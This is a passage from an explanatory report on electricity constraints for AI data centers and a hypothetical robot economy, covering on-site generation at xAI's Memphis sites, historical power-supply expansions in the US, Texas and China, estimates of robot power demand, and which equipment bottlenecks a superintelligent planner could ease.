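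AI work makes the problem harder because thousands of chips start and stop together. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the load can swing by more than half of a server's rated power within a second. Generators can't follow such swings, so an isolated site adds batteries, flywheels or other heavy spinning machines to absorb them.

Builders have spent less on spare equipment by accepting more interruptions. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of Meta's AI data centers have no backup generators and aim for only 99% availability, which allows about 88 hours of downtime a year. A company training a model can accept this because it can save its progress and resume, but a bank or a hospital could not.

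Getting an air permit is usually the slowest step that developers can't speed up by spending more. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of any one major pollutant needs a full federal review, with air modelling and public comment. A permit can take a year or more even in fast states such as Texas, and developers now choose sites partly by how quickly each state issues permits.

### How xAI powered its data centers in Memphis

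The best-known data center to generate its own power is Colossus, which Elon Musk's AI company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. The 140-megawatt site came online in 2024 after 122 days. The grid could supply only 8 megawatts at first, according to Works in Progress. To avoid the queue for new turbines, xAI rented 16-megawatt turbines that travel on ordinary trucks. It also used 34 truck-mounted piston engines, and Tesla batteries to smooth the load. The company eventually installed 422 megawatts of turbines, far more than the first phase needed, partly because it kept expanding. It planned to switch to grid power after the utility upgraded its lines and to keep the generators as backup.

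Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which can worsen breathing problems, rose sharply in nearby areas after the turbines arrived.

xAI put the power plant for its second, larger data center, Colossus 2, across a state border. The data center is in Memphis, a few hundred metres north of Mississippi, where an xAI affiliate bought the plant's land in July 2025. Mississippi classed the company's trailer-mounted turbines as temporary, which let it run them for up to 12 months without an air permit. Opponents are challenging that exemption in federal court. In March 2026, eight months after the purchase, the state approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity.

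The xAI sites show that a determined builder can get hundreds of megawatts within months by renting equipment. But other companies already owned that equipment, and there was only enough for the first few builders. Later builders have had to order new machines.

### What speed was worth

Opening early is worth far more to a data center than cheap power. Pandey and colleagues calculate that opening a 200-megawatt site six months earlier brings in $1 billion to $1.2 billion in rent. The nine-turbine plant for such a site would cost about $500 million, so the extra rent would cover it twice. Holbrook and colleagues claim that a gigawatt can earn $100 billion a year if the owner sells the output of its own AI models, which would repay a $5 billion power plant in 20 days. That $100 billion is about ten times the rental income and assumes the best case for a leading company at 2026 prices. At the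 rental rate, the same plant costs about half a year's income, and the owner also has to pay for the chips.

Even the lower figure explains why builders accept inefficient generators. It also makes data centers an unusual test of whether power shortages limit industrial expansion. Electricity is one of an aluminium smelter's largest costs, so paying double for it would ruin most smelters. A factory could pay as much for power as AI companies do only if its products earned as much per megawatt as computing does, or if its owner wanted them urgently enough to ignore the price.

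### Queues for the substitutes

Buyers now have to wait for the substitutes too. In September 2026 Holbrook and colleagues counted 75 GW of firm orders for on-site power at AI data centers, about 20 GW of it ordered between April and June. They expected only about 3 GW of American computing to run on such plants by the end of the year. The orders include some heavy-duty turbines, so part of the 75 GW overlaps with the makers' backlogs described earlier. *The Great Power Up*, a report by the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes both piston engines and turbines as harder to get than transformers.

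These waits are still shorter, at about one to three years, than the five years for heavy-duty turbines, and supply has responded faster. In a year, the number of makers with large orders for on-site data-center power rose from 12 to 22. Ship-engine builders such as Wärtsilä can make power-plant engines in the same factories, and some generator makers already produced the diesel version for backup power. ProEnergy rebuilds engines from old Boeing 747s as power turbines. Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet, sold its first 1.2 GW of turbines before it finished testing the engine. A few buyers have also begun to resell turbines ordered for failed projects.

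Buying equipment is easier than getting the gas pipeline, air permit, lender and electricians that a site also needs, and Holbrook and colleagues report growing shortages of workers. The largest isolated site so far, a campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, was about to open in September 2026 with more than 500 piston engines. The engines can produce 2.3 GW to supply 1.4 GW of computing. If other sites need the same proportion of spare capacity, the 75 GW on order will support about 45 GW of computing.

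## How fast have countries expanded their power supply before?

In 2025 China increased its generating capacity by 16%, a rate that would double it in a little under five years. The United States managed about 6% a year in two earlier building booms, during the Second World War and around 2002, which would double capacity in about twelve years. All three expansions were far slower than the yearly doubling that some writers expect of an economy run by AI.

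Generating capacity and electricity output can grow at very different rates. Wind and solar made up 47.3% of China's capacity at the end of 2025 but produced 22% of that year's electricity, according to China's State Council (2026). On average, a gigawatt of China's other plants produced about three times as much electricity as a gigawatt of wind and solar. The table lists capacity and output separately. A doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the yearly growth in percent.

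| Case | Starting capacity | Added | Capacity growth, doubling time | Energy growth, doubling time | Time to operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US at war | 40 GW, end of 1940 | About 2.5 GW in 1941 | 6% a year, 12 years | 10 to 12% a year in 1939–44, 6 to 7 years | Probably 2 to 3 years |
| US gas boom | About 850 GW, end of 2001 | 58 GW in 2002, 48 GW in 2003 | 6% a year, 12 years | 2.4% a year in 1992–2003, 29 years | Typically 2 to 3 years |
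| Texas lines | New lines, no plants | Nearly 3,600 miles, about 650 a year | One programme, so no rate | None | 5 to 6 years from the plan, over 8 from the law |
| China, 2025 | 3,350 GW, end of 2024 | 540 GW | 16% a year, 4.6 years | 7% a year in 2015–25, 10 years | About 3 years to build the longest line |
| China, year to October 2026 | 3,750 GW | 410 GW | 11% a year, 6.7 years | About 5% in early 2026, 13 years | As in 2025 |

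### The United States in the Second World War

American utilities had 40.3 GW of capacity at the end of 1940, 1.4 GW more than a year earlier, according to Time's *1940, The First Year of War Economy*. The net addition in 1939 was similar, at 1.3 GW, according to a Federal Power Commission figure in *1939 A Record Breaking Year in Electricity*. For 1941 the utilities planned 3.1 GW and completed about 2.5 GW. Schell (1942), in *The Electric Utilities and the War*, attributes the shortfall to shortages of materials, labour troubles and turbine makers busy with other work. Time had already asked whether General Electric and Westinghouse, overloaded with defence orders, could find enough skilled workers for the utilities' plans.

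In 1938 the Federal Power Commission and the War Department warned that a war would cause widespread shortages of generating capacity (Emanuel, Rogers and Rickerson, *Powering the Fight*, 2026). The utilities disagreed, and in June 1940 the president of their trade association promised that power supply "need place no limitations on the production of munitions of war". Within three weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor, he reported the 0.6 GW shortfall.

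That December the industry listed new plants totaling 3.7 GW for 1942, 2.7 GW for 1943 and at least 1.4 GW for 1944. If utilities built everything on the list, they had about 50 GW of capacity by the end of 1944, growing by around 6% a year. The 1944 list was still incomplete, which suggests that a new plant took two or three years from order to operation.

Electricity output grew almost twice as fast as capacity. It rose by 73% between 1939 and 1944, according to *Electrical Power*, a web page that gives no source for the figure. Carter's *Index of industrial production-all utilities*, which also covers gas supply, shows a rise of 63%. Plants must have been running for many more hours, and they had the spare capacity to do this. At the end of 1941, the utilities' capacity still exceeded peak demand by over 9 GW.

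Much of that spare capacity was in the wrong place, so utilities connected their networks into power pools and shared it. Aluminium production in Arkansas needed 120 megawatts when the whole state had 100. Eleven utilities in the region agreed to supply it together, and expected new connecting lines to free another 200 megawatts from plants they already owned. A pool in the Northwest combined 3.3 gigawatts. In May 1942 the War Production Board, which directed the war economy, made such sharing compulsory.

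Industrial output grew faster than electricity generation, which in turn grew faster than generating capacity. Carter's figures for all American industry show output multiplying by 2.2 between 1939 and 1944, a doubling time of about four and a half years. An expansion that starts with idle plants and convertible factories can grow faster than its power supply for several years.

Government control of materials helped war plants get power, but it also limited what utilities could build. From 1943 the board divided the country's steel, copper and aluminium among 13 agencies, one of which claimed materials for the utilities, according to the board's *War Production in 1944*. Utilities could keep only 60% of their 1940 stocks of major materials, and the board seldom let them install spare equipment. Engineers responded with simpler designs. Schell describes a timber-framed substation that needed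 a few hundred pounds of steel instead of 20,000. Federal loans paid for some new plants, including a hydroelectric project in Washington State.

*Electrical Power* claims that the country never had to ration electricity, but Emanuel and colleagues describe national conservation rules, voltage drops and occasional interruptions at factories and aluminium smelters. Most plants coped by changing their shifts. In the First World War, by contrast, poorly connected networks had forced manufacturers to cut production.

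When weapons orders stopped, industrial output fell by about a quarter between 1944 and 1946, but utility output kept rising, slowly at first and then faster. Carter's index for electricity alone rose by 35% between 1947 and 1950, or about 10% a year. The wartime growth in energy was therefore not unusual for its time, since American utilities matched it in peacetime.

### The American gas boom

The United States added 58 GW of capacity in 2002 and 48 GW in 2003, its two largest yearly additions up to then, according to EIA's *Slower Growth for U.S. Electricity Generation in 2003* (2004). Four-fifths of the 2003 additions ran on gas. Total capacity was 948 GW at the end of that year.

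EIA's *Recent mix of electric generating capacity additions more diverse* (2011) explains that gas plants were cheap, fairly clean and easy to site. A growing pipeline network could supply them, and builders typically needed two or three years for a plant and could order the same few turbine models repeatedly. Many states had also opened power generation to competition, so independent companies could build without first convincing a regulator that customers needed the plant. Developers built because they expected high prices, not because of a government program or guaranteed purchases, and too many of them built at once.

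The country got very little extra electricity from this building. In 2003 capacity rose by 4.8% but generation by only 0.6%. Owners had expected to run their combined-cycle plants, which reuse exhaust heat, 50 to 70% of the time, but in 2003 the plants ran about 34% of the time. Demand had grown slowly, and the gas price paid by power plants jumped by 51% that year to a record, which made coal plants cheaper to run by comparison.

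From 2005 the United States added only 12 to 21 GW a year, 64 to 79% below the 2002 peak. Some of that was wind and coal, so orders for gas turbines probably fell further. A turbine usually leaves the factory a year or more before its plant opens, so the makers' American work was already declining while record numbers of plants were still opening. Halls built to assemble large turbines have few other uses, and the makers were left with underused space and machines and too little work for their trained fitters. That experience is one reason they are cautious about expanding now.

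Shale gas later brought fuel prices down, and by 2011 the power plants were competing with coal in parts of the eastern United States. But that did little to help factories that had lost their orders years before.

### Building lines before power plants in Texas

Texas has a lot of wind in the west and most of its people in the east. In the early 2000s, nobody would finance a wind farm without a line to carry its power, and utilities could not justify a line without wind farms to use it. The state solved this by building the lines first, in a program called Competitive Renewable Energy Zones (CREZ).

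According to Littlechild and Baldick's *The Significance of the Texas CREZ Process for Transmission Planning Today* (2026), Texas passed the CREZ law in 2005, and the state utility commission chose five zones in 2007. In 2008 the commission approved a plan for lines that could support about 18,500 megawatts of wind, and in March 2009 it selected the companies to build them. The nearly 3,600 miles of line were essentially complete by the end of January 2014. The paper began as an AI-written draft that the two professors edited, but its dates agree with those in the Baker Institute's *Texas CREZ Lines*.

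The program was fast because the state settled the hardest questions once, for all the lines. The law let the commission approve lines without the usual proof that each was necessary. All electricity customers on the Texas grid shared the cost under an existing rule, so nobody had to negotiate over who would benefit. The companies had to apply for their routes within a year. The state still reviewed each route, but in about 80% of cases the company, the commission's staff and the landowners or other objectors agreed or nearly agreed on it. Because the lines stayed within Texas, the builders also avoided the separate state approvals that delayed SunZia.

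Even so, more than three years passed between the law and the choice of builders, and the commission was approving routes until 2011. Crews then finished most of the work in two to three years. In 2013, the year before CREZ was finished, the country completed nearly 4,000 miles of high-voltage line, about twelve times the 2024 total, according to *Fewer New Miles* (2025) by ACEG, a group that campaigns for more transmission.

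Texas's fast buildout of transmission lines for wind power was planned at almost $5 billion for nearly 3,000 miles, but ended up costing over $7 billion. Part of the increase paid for extra miles, but the cost per mile also rose by about a sixth. Littlechild and Baldick cite a study that found losses, mostly uncompensated, of up to $241 million for households near the lines. The state built the lines for future wind farms, and more than 15 GW of new generation followed, according to RMI's *Energy Zones In Action*. If the wind farms had not been built, the state would have been left with expensive, unused lines.

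CREZ ended because Texas had built what it planned. In 2019 the legislature made it harder for new companies to build lines that connect to existing utilities' equipment, which reduced the competition CREZ had relied on. Texas went back to planning lines ahead of demand in 2024, this time for the oil and gas region of West Texas.

### China's record years

China's generating capacity grew by about 540 GW in 2025 to reach 3,890 GW, according to official figures in pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). That increase equals about two-fifths of the total capacity of US power plants. Solar accounted for 315 GW and wind for 119 GW. Thermal plants, which mostly burn coal, grew by 6% to just over 1,500 GW, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026), which implies an increase of around 85 GW. Solar capacity grew by 35%, and at that rate it would double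 in 2.3 years.

Energy grew much more slowly. S&P Global reports that China's electricity use rose from 5,000 TWh in 2015 to more than 10,000 TWh in 2025, which is about 7% a year. Yang Kun, executive vice chairman of the China Electricity Council, an industry body, called this growth "unprecedented among major economies". That is probably true of the amount, but American utilities achieved a higher growth rate in the 1940s. China added an average of about 500 TWh a year, equivalent to 57 GW running continuously, or roughly half the electricity American industry uses in a year.

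Several advantages helped China build quickly. Its factories can make far more solar panels than the country installs, and the panels are standard products that crews can put up on many sites at once. For years the government guaranteed the price that wind and solar farms would receive. Two state-owned companies run nearly the whole grid, and central planners approve the major lines, so a line does not need separate permission from each province it crosses. The longest line runs about 2,000 miles from Xinjiang in the far west to Anhui in the east and can carry 12 GW, more than the largest American power plant produces. Construction began in 2016, and the line entered service in 2019. The SunZia line in the United States, about a quarter as long, took 17 years to reach construction.

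China's expansion slowed in 2026. Capacity reached 4,160 GW at the end of October, up 10.9% from a year earlier, according to WAM's *China’s installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026). China added about 124 GW of solar in the first ten months, less than half what it added in the same months of 2025, based on totals in pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026). The main reason is that since June 2025 new wind and solar farms have had to sell at market prices and bid for a limited amount of price support. Developers had rushed to finish projects before the change, so the 2025 record includes some solar farms that would otherwise have opened in 2026.

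China also has more plants than it needs at most hours. Its plants ran for an average of 2,406 hours between January and October 2026, 214 fewer than a year before. Demand peaked at 1,551 GW in July, when capacity was about 4,040 GW, according to Global Times' *China's electricity generation capacity hits 4.04 billion kilowatts by end-June* (2026). That gap overstates the surplus because nearly a third of the capacity was solar. Output from coal and gas plants fell slightly from January to October, according to The Business Times' *China's fossil fuel power tips towards annual drop on green boom* (2026), so new wind and solar farms have been replacing fuel as well as meeting new demand. Xinhua's *China's installed power capacity registers steady growth* (2026) reports that electricity use rose by 5.4% in the first four months, while capacity at the end of April was 14.2% higher than a year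 before.

The Chinese government's target of 3,600 GW of wind and solar by 2035, up from about 2,040 GW in October 2026, implies even slower growth, at 6 to 7% a year. China reached its previous target, set for 2030, about six years early, so this one may be cautious too.

### Why these rates are a floor

The four cases show speeds that a determined country with similar advantages should be able to match, but not how fast it could go if it needed much more power. The gas boom ended because developers had built too many plants, and China slowed down while it still had spare factories and power plants. Neither country came near the most it could build. In wartime America, shortages of equipment, materials and workers did hold utilities back, but partly because the government was sending the same resources to ships, aircraft and munitions. None of these countries put most of its industrial effort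 into power supply, as an economy trying to double quickly might.

Some of the rates are also too high to use as a minimum for sustained growth. China's capacity grew 16% in a year when developers were rushing to meet a deadline, and most of the new capacity was solar. The 7% annual growth in energy that it sustained for a decade is a safer guide for a large country. The wartime rate of 10 to 12% relied on running existing plants for longer. Once plants are running as much as they can, further growth requires new equipment.

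## How much power would factories and robots need?

Running 20 million robots would take about 28 GW, roughly what all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw at full power. A billion robots would take about 1,400 GW, almost three times what American power plants produce on average. Those figures exclude the factories, which would probably need more electricity than the robots once the existing buildings were full.

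### The basic sum

In the growth model behind Binder's forecast of yearly doubling, a robot's body draws about 1 kW. The AI that controls the robot runs in a data center, on servers that draw about 12 kW each and can perform 30 petaflop/s. One petaflop/s is a million billion arithmetic operations a second. If each robot needs one petaflop/s, a server can control 30 robots, and computing adds 12 ÷ 30 = 0.4 kW per robot:

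power = number of robots × (1 kW + 0.4 kW)

American power plants produced an average of 506 GW in 2025. The world generates a little over 30,000 TWh a year, an average of about 3.5 TW. Twenty million robots would therefore use about 5.5% of American output, and a billion would use 40% of the world's. Both percentages assume the robots work day and night.

### What a robot's body uses

A humanoid robot on sale today uses much less than 1 kW. *Stay Seated* (2026) measured the power leaving the battery of Unitree's child-sized G1, which drew 111 watts standing and 101 watts seated. Sitting saved only 10 watts, so most of the power must go to things the robot needs in any posture, such as its computer and sensors. Each figure comes from a single minute in which the robot did no work.

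The robot in *X2-N* (2026), which is 1.3 metres tall and weighs 31 kg, drew 128 to 173 watts while walking and 94 to 111 watts while rolling on wheels. Allowing for charging losses, a small robot that walks all day would need about 0.2 kW.

Full-size robots are heavier and have to lift things. The robot maker Figure claims that its 2.3 kWh battery lasts up to five hours at peak performance, or 0.46 kW, according to OODA Loop's *Figure unveils fireproof humanoid robot battery with 94% more energy capacity*. Tesla's Optimus V2 reportedly manages about two hours of active work on a battery of the same size, or a little over 1 kW. Binder's number is therefore reasonable for a large robot doing hard physical work, but too high for a small one.

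Binder expects robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, rather than humanoid robots, to do much of the work. An excavator uses tens of kilowatts whether a person or a computer drives it. The sums below include that power under factory machinery.

### How much computing a robot needs

The estimate of one petaflop/s comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He gave most weight to the method that estimates how much arithmetic a computer would need to imitate the brain's mechanisms closely enough to perform the same tasks. The brain passes roughly 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second across its synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. If imitating each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

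One petaflop/s, or 10^15 FLOP/s, is the middle of that range. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that this much is enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is necessary below 10%. He warns readers not to put too much weight on the numbers. The estimate covers only arithmetic, and a real system also needs enough memory and fast enough connections to keep its chips busy. Because of these limits, servers seldom reach their rated speed, so a robot that needs one petaflop/s may occupy more than a thirtieth of a server.

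| Assumption | Power per robot | 20 million robots | 1 billion robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kW body, 1 petaflop/s | 1.4 kW | 28 GW | 1.4 TW |
| Small robot as measured, 0.2 kW | 0.6 kW | 12 GW | 0.6 TW |
| Figure's claim, 0.46 kW | 0.9 kW | 17 GW | 0.9 TW |
| 0.01 petaflop/s | 1.0 kW | 20 GW | 1.0 TW |
| 10 petaflop/s | 5 kW | 100 GW | 5 TW |
| 100 petaflop/s | 41 kW | 820 GW | 41 TW |

Uncertainty about computing affects the total far more than uncertainty about the robot's body. Replacing the 1 kW figure for the body with the measured one cuts the total by a little more than half, while ten times as much computing would more than triple it.

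Robots that each need a hundred petaflop/s, as in the last row, are unlikely to cause a power shortage, because few people would buy them. Each would need more than three servers, which cost about $1.4 million at the model's price of $425,000 per server, including the data center. A robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock saves about $260,000 a year, so the servers would take more than five years to pay for themselves, compared with about half a year at ten petaflop/s. Robots that need ten petaflop/s are the more serious case for power supply because they would still be a good investment. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the power needed for a given amount of computing should fall over time.

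### Making the robots

Binder notes that humanoid robots, like cars, are made of metal, motors, batteries and electronics, so the energy needed to make a car is a sensible starting point. Life-cycle studies of cars typically find around 40 megajoules (11 kWh) per kilogram, counting everything from the ore to final assembly, which would be about 0.7 MWh for a 60 kg robot. A robot has more motors and electronics per kilogram than a car, so a cautious estimate is three times as much, or about 2 MWh.

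Making a robot takes about 2 MWh of electricity, which a robot drawing 1.4 kW uses in two months. Making its share of a server adds perhaps 0.3 MWh, if a server takes about 10 MWh to make. The 10 MWh figure is a rough allowance, but it would have to be several times too low to affect the result. Making 10 million robots a year, with their servers, would take about 23 TWh, or a constant 2.6 GW.

### Building and running the factories

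New factories need much more energy than new robots do. Epoch AI estimates that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's Texas factory, and 40,000 to 120,000 workers. With 100,000 workers, that is about 1,100 square feet (100 square metres) per worker.

The table estimates the materials and energy needed to build and equip that much space for one robot. The tonnages are rough guesses for a car-type factory, and the energy figures per tonne are typical of current industry.

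| Material | Amount per robot | Electricity, current methods | All energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 20 tonnes | 14 MWh | 110 MWh |
| Cement | 25 tonnes | 2.5 MWh | 25 MWh |
| Aluminium | 1 tonne | 15 MWh | 20 MWh |
| Total | | About 30 MWh | About 155 MWh |

Electricity supplies only about a fifth of this energy today, because blast furnaces burn coal and cement kilns burn various fuels. Nearly half of that electricity goes to making aluminium. An economy that replaced those fuels with electricity would need up to five times as much electricity to make its building materials.

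The machines in the finished factory also need power. American industry, including mining, construction and farming, drew 119 GW on average in 2025 and employs around 24 million people, or 5 kW per worker. About half of that electricity goes to producing metals, chemicals and other materials, so 2.5 kW per worker is a fair estimate for the rest. That is more than the robot and its computing use together.

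### The total at three sizes

The next table adds up these parts. It assumes that the number of robots has doubled in the past year, so half of them are new, and that the first 50 million work in existing factories. The 50 million figure is a guess. Factories around the world employ more than 400 million people, but American factories employ only about 13 million, so a country expanding alone would run out of space sooner. All figures are average electricity demand, with materials made by current methods.

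| Part of the demand | 10 million robots | 100 million robots | 1 billion robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot bodies | 10 GW | 100 GW | 1,000 GW |
| Computing | 4 GW | 40 GW | 400 GW |
| Making robots and servers | 1 GW | 13 GW | 130 GW |
| Machines in new factories | 0 | 125 GW | 2,400 GW |
| Materials for new factories | 0 | 170 GW | 1,700 GW |
| Total | 15 GW | About 450 GW | About 5,600 GW |

With 10 million robots, their bodies use two-thirds of the electricity, and total demand is only 3% of American generation. With 100 million, making steel, aluminium and cement for new factories uses the most, and the total is almost 90% of American generation. With a billion, the machines in the factories use the most, and the total is 1.6 times what the whole world generates now. Making the robots never accounts for more than a tenth of demand, which agrees with Binder's finding that robots and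 chips would be only a small part of an automated economy's output.

Three changes to the assumptions would alter this picture:

- If each robot needed ten petaflop/s, computing would be the largest item at every size, at 40 GW, 400 GW and 4,000 GW.
- If the number of robots doubled every three years instead of every year, fewer new factories would be under construction at any time, and the power needed for materials would fall by about 60%.
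- If a robot working around the clock did the work of four employees, it would need up to four times as much machinery and factory space. The last two rows would grow by the same factor, but the economy would also produce more.

The estimate for materials is probably too low in one respect. A factory has to be ready before its robots can start work, so in a year of rapid growth builders would be using steel and cement for the next year's larger number of robots.

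### How soon there could be millions of robots

Companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Binder checks his model against an Epoch AI range of 5 to 15 million a year in 2030, but Epoch AI gives that range only as the number of robots that the supply of reducers for robot joints could support if it grew 10 to 30 times.

Epoch AI's own forecast for humanoid output is lower. It assumes that robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027 and that money is no obstacle. Epoch AI considers output of 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and new factories open on schedule. It thinks more than 15 million would require unusual luck. Much of 2028 would go into building factories, which takes six to nine months in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries.

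These forecasts assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. Epoch AI does not model a superintelligent AI directing it, or robots helping to build more robots, either of which could raise the forecasts.

If factories made 10 million robots a year, running each year's output would add about 14 GW of power demand. American AI data centers are expected to add more than that in 2026 alone. A power shortage is therefore unlikely to hold back the first few million robots, except where data centers have already taken the local supply.

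### When spare supply runs out

Duke University estimated that brief cuts in power use would free 76 GW of capacity on American grids. At about 1.5 kW per robot, including the energy to make it, that would support around 50 million robots in existing factories. If each robot needed ten petaflop/s of computing, the same capacity would support only about 15 million. But AI data centers, including those running the AI that plans the expansion, could use up that capacity first, and American robots might then need new power plants from the start.

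China has more spare generating capacity. Its thermal plants have about 1,500 GW of capacity and run roughly half the time. Running them 70% of the time would supply about 300 GW more, enough for around 80 million robots on the assumptions in the table, including many in new factories. China would have to burn much more coal, and it could not run every plant that hard because it needs some in reserve for when demand peaks.

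Spare supply would therefore run out at between 15 million and 80 million robots, depending mostly on the country and on how much computing each robot needs. After that, demand would rise much faster than the number of robots, because new robots would need new factories. Going from 50 million to 100 million robots in a year would take about 370 GW of additional steady power. China added an average of 57 GW a year between 2015 and 2025, and at that rate supplying the additional power would take more than six years.

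## Which of these delays could a superintelligence shorten?

A superintelligence could remove most of the paperwork delays if governments agreed, and it could perhaps double the output of some existing factories. It could not quickly multiply the supply of turbines and transformers, because that takes furnaces, presses and trained crews that do not exist yet. These estimates assume that AI better than any human organisation does the planning, engineering and coordination, while people still do the physical work with today's machines.

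| Delay | What better planning changes | What needs machines or hands | What needs consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting behind other buyers | Equipment goes first to sites that are ready | A shorter queue for everyone needs more output | Putting one buyer ahead of the rest |
| Too few factories | Idle capacity comes into use | New furnaces, presses and crews | The owners' decision to invest |
| Casting, drying, testing | Less scrap and less waiting between steps | More furnaces raise volume but do not speed up any one part | Buyers' trust in new designs |
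| Site construction | Trades and materials arrive in the right order | Cranes, welders, electricians | Permits and labour rules |
| Approvals | Engineering studies take days | Very little | Almost everything else |

### Moving one buyer to the front

Governments can already make a factory serve one customer first. The War Production Board did it in the Second World War, and the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the American president require companies to fill national-defence contracts before others. Suppose a president used that power to give a robot programme everything GE Vernova makes in 2027, about 22 GW if the company keeps to its plans. The table shows the company's 116 GW queue from mid-2026 and the total gigawatts delivered since then.

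| By the end of | Other customers, no priority | Other customers, with priority | Robot programme | Factory total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 32 GW | 10 GW | 22 GW | 32 GW |
| 2028 | 56 GW | 34 GW | 22 GW | 56 GW |
| 2029 | 83 GW | 61 GW | 22 GW | 83 GW |
| 2030 | 113 GW | 91 GW | 22 GW | 113 GW |

Giving one buyer priority doesn't change the factories' total output, so other buyers wait longer. A buyer who expected a turbine in January 2027 waits another year, and the last buyer in the queue waits until autumn 2031 instead of the start of that year. Until the queue clears, the other customers have 22 GW less than they would have had, which is more than three times the amount by which the grid operator PJM missed its reserve target.

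If GE Vernova's customers resemble Mitsubishi's, most of the losers would be utilities and independent power producers, along with the homes and businesses they supply. Some of those utilities ordered turbines because data centers had asked for power, so the programme might delay the computing that its own robots need. The programme would gain about 20 GW of steady power if the turbines ran 90% of the time. That would support about 13 million robots in existing factories, or between four and five million if they also needed new factories.

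A planner with good information could help the programme with less harm to everyone else. Developers reserve turbines for projects that later fail, and some turbines arrive at sites that have no gas pipeline or permit. If one in ten of the turbines due in 2027 were heading for such a site, the planner could put 2.2 GW to use earlier by redirecting them, without taking power from anyone who was ready to use it. It could also run energy-hungry work in the hours when power plants stand idle. Robots can help a little by charging off-peak, although their batteries last only a few hours.

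Substituting one kind of equipment for another increases total supply only if the factories making the substitute have spare capacity. This is true of solar panels, since Chinese factories can produce far more than China installs. It is mostly not true of aircraft-derived turbines, which need the same kind of cast blades as large turbines. A planner that moved buyers from large turbines to these smaller ones would generally leave them waiting for castings from the same foundries.

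### Could better direction raise output tenfold?

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) gives a much higher estimate of what direction alone could do. Forethought is a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, and its note describes a first stage in which AI directs human workers before robots can replace them. Workers wear phones or other sensors, and the AI follows what they do and gives each of them advice on the spot. It also uses the recordings to improve whole factories and coordinates the many crews on a complicated project. The result is about ten times as much physical output:

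| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 times |
| More manual workers | About 2 times |
| Together | 12 times, which Forethought rounds down to about 10 |

The first figure draws on studies that found a firm's best workers to be 1.5 to 2 times as productive as the average, and on American labourers' pay, which ranges from $13 to $26 an hour. The second comes from the gap between top firms and the average firm. The third assumes that office workers whose jobs AI has taken over move into manual work. Forethought calls the note rough and says it is less confident than usual in the methods.

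The estimate treats twice as many workers, each twice as productive, as four times the labour, and assumes that output also rises fourfold. It leaves out machines, and economists usually expect a smaller increase when the equipment stays the same. In a common textbook formula, output grows with labour to the power of 0.6, roughly labour's share of income, so four times the labour gives 4^0.6, or about 2.3 times the output. Multiplying by three for better organisation gives about seven times the output.

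Even seven is far too high for a turbine factory. The formula assumes that a plant can always use extra workers productively, but extra shifts raise gas turbine production only marginally, as Turbomachinery Magazine explained. The threefold gain from organisation is also doubtful, because it measures how far an average firm trails the best, and three experienced companies already dominate this market. Some of the gap between firms also comes from better equipment, which better instructions can't provide.

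A better-run foundry would still produce more. Suppose one large blade in four is scrapped, and closer control of the process cuts that to one in ten. The same furnaces would then yield 20% more good blades. If better maintenance and scheduling also got 30% more out of the furnaces and machine tools, output would rise by a little over half. These figures are guesses, since foundries do not publish their scrap rates. A tenfold increase would take a much larger change, such as furnaces that each did several times as much work.

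Transformer factories have more slack. Plants for large units run at about 70% of capacity, and makers blame much of that on a shortage of specialist workers. Running them at 95% would raise output by 36%. Winding coils is skilled handwork, and an AI that watches every turn and catches mistakes early should help most there. If it also raised the crews' pace by half, and the ovens and test halls could keep up, output would double. Core steel might then be the next shortage, because an economy building millions of robots would also need the mills to make steel for electric motors.

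Forethought does not mention turbine or transformer factories. It does warn that, in the later stage when robots build robots, one kind of equipment could hold back growth if its cost fell slowly and nothing could replace it. Heavy-duty turbines may be that kind of equipment. Judging by evidence from today's factories, a superintelligence that only directed the work would probably take a year or two to raise turbine output by half and as much as double transformer output.

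### Getting makers to build more factories

A larger increase in turbine output needs new factories, which turbine makers are reluctant to build because demand might collapse. Better forecasts from a superintelligence would help only if the makers believed them. With a guaranteed purchase, the buyer takes on that risk by promising to pay for a fixed number of turbines even if it no longer wants them.

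The guarantee would have to cover the price as well as the number of units. Suppose a maker makes a profit of $15 on each $100 unit. If it doubles its output and the extra supply lowers prices by 8%, it earns $7 on each of two units, or $14 in total, which is less than before. It may therefore prefer a long queue. The guarantee would also have to cover the foundries and forges, which would otherwise take the same risk for a smaller share of the profit.

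Money would probably not be the obstacle to expanding turbine production. Mitsubishi is doubling its large-turbine capacity for a little over $600 million, which suggests that doubling assembly across the industry would cost a few billion dollars. Foundries and forges would add to that, but a single one-gigawatt data center costs about $35 billion. A state or an AI company that badly wanted more turbines could pay for the factories outright.

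Even with a guarantee, a new factory takes one to two years to build today, according to Forethought, which notes that very ambitious projects have taken less than one. Equipping the factory is often harder than constructing the building. Some machinery for large transformers takes two to four years to obtain, and its manufacturers have queues and suppliers of their own. A planner could shorten this wait by buying used machines or by moving machine tools from factories that make less urgent goods, though someone would have to agree to give up those goods.

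Standard designs would save time in either kind of factory. AI engineers could finish the drawings for a custom transformer in hours, but a standard unit needs no new drawings and can go into production before anyone buys it. Crews would also get faster at winding coils by making the same one repeatedly. Utilities would have to accept units that suit their sites a little less well, which depends more on habit and trust than on engineering.

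### Work that takes a fixed time

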